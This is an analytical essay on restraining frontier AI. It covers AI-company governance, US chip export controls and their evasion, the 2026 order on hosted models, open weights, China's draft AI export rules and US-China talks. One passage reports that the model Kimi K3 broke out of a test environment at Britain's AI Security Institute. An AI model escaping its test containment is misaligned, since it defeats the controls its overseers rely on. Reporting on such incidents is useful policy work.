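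The fear of a cartel is reasonable. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to make exhausts cleaner than the law required, an agreement that grew out of legitimate cooperation on cleaner exhausts. AI companies could similarly agree on a weak safety standard and present it as a common one. They could also spend less on new models and face less pressure to cut the prices of old ones.

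New competitors make an antitrust exemption harder to design. If an agreement leaves them out, they can overtake the companies that slowed down, and if it binds them, it may keep them permanently behind. A public agency could address this by setting the limit itself, publishing its reasons and giving the limit an end date, while the companies remain forbidden to discuss prices or customers with each other. Gan supports separating rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

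### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Some AI companies have tried to build restraint into their legal structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped investors' profits and left the non-profit's board in control.

That control failed its most public test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that a board with full legal authority can't do much if the staff can leave and join a rival. But the board had explained itself badly, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit.

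In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit still has formal control because it kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors.

Other structures failed with less publicity. Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024, little more than a year after he founded it. Suleyman's company, Inflection, remained a benefit corporation, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license the company's models.

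Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without its consent. The trust has not been through a public fight like OpenAI's. It was in place both when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview and when the company dropped its promise to pause, so it seems to let the company hold back but not require it to.

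Both companies confidentially filed for share listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Public shareholders will expect growth, which makes a long pause harder to defend. Bergmayer suggests that an upcoming listing can also make companies cautious, because they aren't yet sure the financial markets will approve of them.

A listing also makes a benefit corporation's promises slightly easier to enforce. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for ignoring the public interest. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $20 billion if the company were worth a trillion dollars. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. The people a model might harm still can't sue under this rule unless they own shares.

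## Can governments restrict AI when trade pulls the other way?

A law can bind every competitor in a country at once, which voluntary pledges couldn't do. But governments also want the sales and foreign influence that come from exporting AI. American officials have tried to restrict foreign access to chips, hosted models and, much more hesitantly, model weights. In October 2026 China proposed controls of its own, although its companies had won many of their foreign users by giving models away.

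### Chips, and the money in selling them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance limits, and anyone shipping a chip that exceeds them to a restricted country needs a licence. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan as well as Nvidia in California.

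Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that fell just within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed another, weaker chip. Since then American policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tighter |
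| October 2023 | Stricter limits, and licences for Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" announced, with licensing for the whole world | Tighter, but dropped before companies had to comply |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule abandoned | Looser |
| January 2026 | Licences possible for chips like Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences | Tighter |
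| November 2026 | Limits on rented compute, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The most ambitious attempt was the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on high-end chips and on the weights of certain models. Kharon, a company that analyses trade risks, reports that the Trump administration scrapped the rule 48 hours before it was due to start, calling its requirements burdensome. Nvidia had campaigned against it.

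Chip sellers could also take the end of the diffusion rule to mean that they no longer needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS (2026) said on 31 May that this requirement was older than the diffusion rule and still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had shipped in the intervening year, and that data centres could keep using them.

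The H200 decision is the clearest example of trade competing with control. From 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to license such chips for China and began judging applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take a quarter of the revenue, so it stood to earn money from sales it had previously blocked on security grounds.

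Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in selling to China, which brought in about 13% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, even under the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling more chips there would benefit the United States. Supporters of this view say it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

So far the H200 licences give that argument little support. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chips. If Chinese customers buy few American chips even when they are allowed to, sales can't make them very dependent. Huang could reply that years of restrictions drove them away.

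### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and their data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that renting abroad would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The institute forecast that this share would be nearly a third at the end of 2027, with smuggling supplying another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

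Smuggling AI chips is harder to hide than renting them, though some people try. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that the defendants used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones had gone to China.

BIS acted against both routes in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though some American-owned recipients are exempt. They also need a licence to ship them to any foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

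BIS measures that power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 223 of its newer B300s, exceed the limit.

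A rough calculation shows that the rule restricts training much more than use. The limit of 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training used 40% of that, a company would need about two years to match the largest Chinese training runs so far, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. Using 8-bit numbers might halve those times. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end chips to run Kimi K3, so a rented cluster below the limit could run several copies of it.

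Enforcement depends on the sellers, who have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that a data centre already supplying "significant" power to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, although the rule doesn't define "significant". National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have never been exported.

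The losers are Nvidia, data-centre operators in the five countries and the Chinese developers that rent from them. American cloud companies may gain if the exclusion lets them build in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences.

Politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of obstructing tougher controls, and Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, by saying that Lutnick hadn't wanted to damage relations with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council ended up drafting the rule. That month, Huang resigned over his reported ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, then returned after Trump lobbied Nvidia to take him back. A rule that depends this much on politics could also be reversed quickly.

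### What the chip controls achieved

Export controls have probably kept Chinese training runs small. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest of these runs, about a twenty-fifth of Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, because of better algorithms, distillation, and the fact that leading developers often use more compute than they need.

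Restrictions may also fail because companies evade them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. Singh cites his post on X, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim independently.

The think tank's forecast suggests that perfect enforcement, by ending renting and smuggling, would leave China with about 40% less compute at the end of 2027 than it would otherwise have. Better algorithms would make up for that loss in five to six months if they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, or in three to four months if they cut it to a sixth. These figures are averages, and a company like Moonshot, which rents most of its compute abroad, would lose far more than one with its own chips in China.

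### Hosted access and the order of 12 June

Closed models are the easiest for a government to shut off, because their developers can disable them at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

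The legal tool was again the export licence, which fits hosted models badly. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a customer of a hosted model receives answers while the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009 BIS had advised that providing computing power over the internet was a service outside its export rules. The November rule on rented chips mostly avoids this difficulty by regulating the chips' shipment rather than their rental.

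The directive stopped access to the models, but its effects went far beyond its apparent purpose. American customers lost access too, including any who were using the models to repair software. The department later withdrew the directive, so it only interrupted access. Two months after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which the directive could not have restricted.

The order hurt Anthropic directly, but it may also have hurt American sellers in general. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in India now has to consider that an American official could cut off its supplier overnight, while a model whose weights are on its own servers will keep working. Restricting hosted access can therefore increase demand for models that no government supervises, which is Gomes's argument about displacement applied to whole countries.

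The government also used softer methods. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and in June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to a framework for testing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether companies could still share their models with other governments.

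The tests are officially voluntary, but a company that has seen a competitor's products disappear after one letter has a strong reason to take part. This may get the government quick cooperation without a fight in Congress or the courts. However, outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike, or whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials favoured its developer.

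The exemption for open-weight models makes more sense as trade policy than as safety policy. A government can test a closed model after release and still order changes, but it can stop an open-weight model only before release. However, Chinese developers would probably not have submitted their models, so the tests would have slowed only the American companies that compete with them.

### Why control over weights ends at publication

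American export rules generally don't apply to published technology. The abandoned diffusion rule followed the same principle. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. Regulators had little choice, because requiring a licence can't remove copies already on thousands of computers.

Some chokepoints remain after publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right ones. The obvious candidates are these:

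- Hosting sites. A government could order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. Copies would survive elsewhere, but casual users would have more trouble finding them.
- Cloud companies. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, for instance, and most users of a very large model need someone to run it for them.
- Compute. Limits on chips make it harder to run many copies of a large model or to retrain it.

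Controls on hosts, cloud services and chips work better against large models than small ones. A model that runs on a single graphics card needs no host, no cloud service and no chip that a government could realistically track. These controls therefore become less effective as smaller models gain the abilities of larger ones.

The United States has laws that could restrict foreign models. The Commerce Department can ban technology from countries it considers adversaries, and it used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The president can also impose sanctions, which Bessent threatened in July. But the main sanctions law doesn't let the president block "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material.

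Most of the companies that would lose money from a ban on Chinese model weights are American. They are the cloud providers that sell access to the models and the start-ups that build on them. In July, many of these companies lobbied against a ban.

### Are weights speech?

The US First Amendment protects publication, and courts have partly extended that protection to software. The encryption cases of the 1990s ended before a final ruling, but in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

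Weights are a weaker case because people download them for what they do, not to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study weights, and a developer who publishes them is giving other people information. Courts have not settled the question.

Even if weights are speech, the government could still restrict them under some conditions. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but found that the order was aimed at what the program did. The government must show that such a rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can design a pathogen might well pass this test, but a ban on every model above a certain size would be much harder to defend, since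 most of the models it blocked would be harmless.

Export law also has a precedent. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 2020, computer files for printing guns remain controlled even when someone posts them on the internet, if a machine can use the file directly. Congress or BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous weights. The gun files are still easy to find, though, which suggests that changing the law may be easier than stopping the files from spreading.

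### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

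- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached this level.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten, on measures that include general performance, use, safety and training efficiency.

The parameter test works well for models from Chinese developers, who are short of compute. Many of them build large models that use only a small part of the network for each piece of text, so counting operations understates the models' capability. But a developer can avoid the test by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

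These tests will also become outdated in different ways. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer next year, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below both fixed numbers. The ranking moves with the frontier, so a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming any safer. A ban in the same draft comes closer to targeting a fixed capability. It covers AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, if the AI meets set performance levels and could attack vital infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

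How a model reaches foreign users matters as much as how powerful it is.

| Route abroad for a model above the thresholds | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| Installation on foreign servers that the Chinese company owns | An export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Transfer of the weights to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
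| Open release of new weights | Streamlined procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Not controlled |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported when the draft appeared that it exempted programming interfaces. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that the exemption also covers websites, mobile apps and other online services. China would thus still allow the kind of access that the American directive cut off in June. A company could sell unlimited access to its best model abroad, as long as it kept control of the weights.

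The effect on open-weight models depends on how the automatic licences are used. Global Times, a state newspaper, promises "immediate approval upon filing" in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licences will be mere paperwork or a new way to control the industry. They could start as paperwork and become a means of control, because once every developer has to file before publishing, officials know about each release in advance and can stop it by delaying approval.

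One part of China's new export rules has been in force since 16 October. Companies must now register exports of any listed technology in advance, including sales of ownership and licences for use abroad. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing is collecting information for its final decision. It also traces part of the draft to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had that sale reversed, and the new rules would let them stop similar sales through export law.

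Public consultation ended on 15 November. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, so the ministries don't appear to have adopted a final version by then. In the meantime, the draft may speed up some releases, because weights made public before the rules take effect will stay outside them, which gives a company that fears refusal a reason to publish early.

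### Rules, security or profit?

Some Chinese companies became more cautious in the weeks after the draft. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban on AI for cyberattacks. The timing fits, but the companies may have had other motives, and withholding weights needs a different explanation from reducing hacking abilities.

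Profit explains Alibaba's decision rather well. The company runs a large cloud business and earns more when customers use a model on its servers. It had also kept the weights of some earlier Qwen flagships private in 2025, long before the draft. The draft offers an automatic licence for open releases, so the rules alone didn't force Alibaba to withhold the weights, though they may have made the choice easier to justify to developers who expected free access.

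Profit doesn't explain the weaker hacking abilities as well, because removing such abilities makes a model slightly less useful without attracting new customers. Regulation is a more likely cause, since a developer that isn't sure which technology is prohibited has good reason to avoid anything that might be. In early November, China's economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards.

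Real concern about security may also have contributed. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", and he expected the same of their abilities in biology. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is embarrassing for a company with foreign customers. Chinese developers also worried that Washington would ban their models, and making a model safer removes one argument for a ban.

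A later release would make it easier to tell whether companies withhold model weights for profit or because of government rules. If Beijing approves open releases quickly and Alibaba still keeps its best weights private, profit is the main reason. If Moonshot stops publishing after officials delay a licence, the rules are the main reason, because Moonshot has gained so much from openness.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

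The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI several times this year, but have announced no limits on chips, models or weights. In Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, gives November as the deadline for the next exchange. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

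Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

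At the regional summit that day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has called for international cooperation and offered open-source AI to developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His offer is in tension with his own ministries' draft, though a government can share older models while withholding its newest ones.

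Trade sets the limits of these talks. The two countries have a truce on tariffs and export restrictions until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China says the November chip rule breaks the understandings behind the truce and has threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip and weapon makers need. The presidents were due to meet again in December.

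### Can rivals keep a limit in place?

The United States and China now both restrict the spread of AI out of self-interest, the United States to keep its lead and China to keep its best technology. This can be read as encouraging for containment, because self-interest is usually more reliable than a promise and neither country needs to trust the other.

The pessimistic reading is that a government willing to trade such limits away will eventually get an offer it accepts. In November 2025, the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The H200 licences followed within months.

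American chip policy has loosened twice and tightened twice in less than two years, which supports the pessimists' doubts about any particular rule. But some limits can last despite rivalry. Throughout those changes, China has been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally, and that limit is now four years old. Rivalry does seem to prevent states from limiting themselves. The American chip rules and the Chinese draft restrict what leaves each country, and neither slows development at home.

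Export limits between rivals are poorly suited to stopping the people most likely to misuse a given level of AI capability. A criminal doesn't need the best model or to be in China, and can download weights that both governments have left outside their controls. China and the United States share an interest in preventing this misuse. China's commerce ministry named attacks by "non-state actors" among its reasons for the draft export controls, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). American officials have the same fear.

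The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together while they built thousands of warheads against each other, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI might commit both governments to test open-weight models for a few dangerous abilities before release. Neither side would have to slow down, and each could check the other's published models itself. But Chinese developers would lose some of the openness that won them customers, and the US government has so far exempted open-weight models from its own tests.
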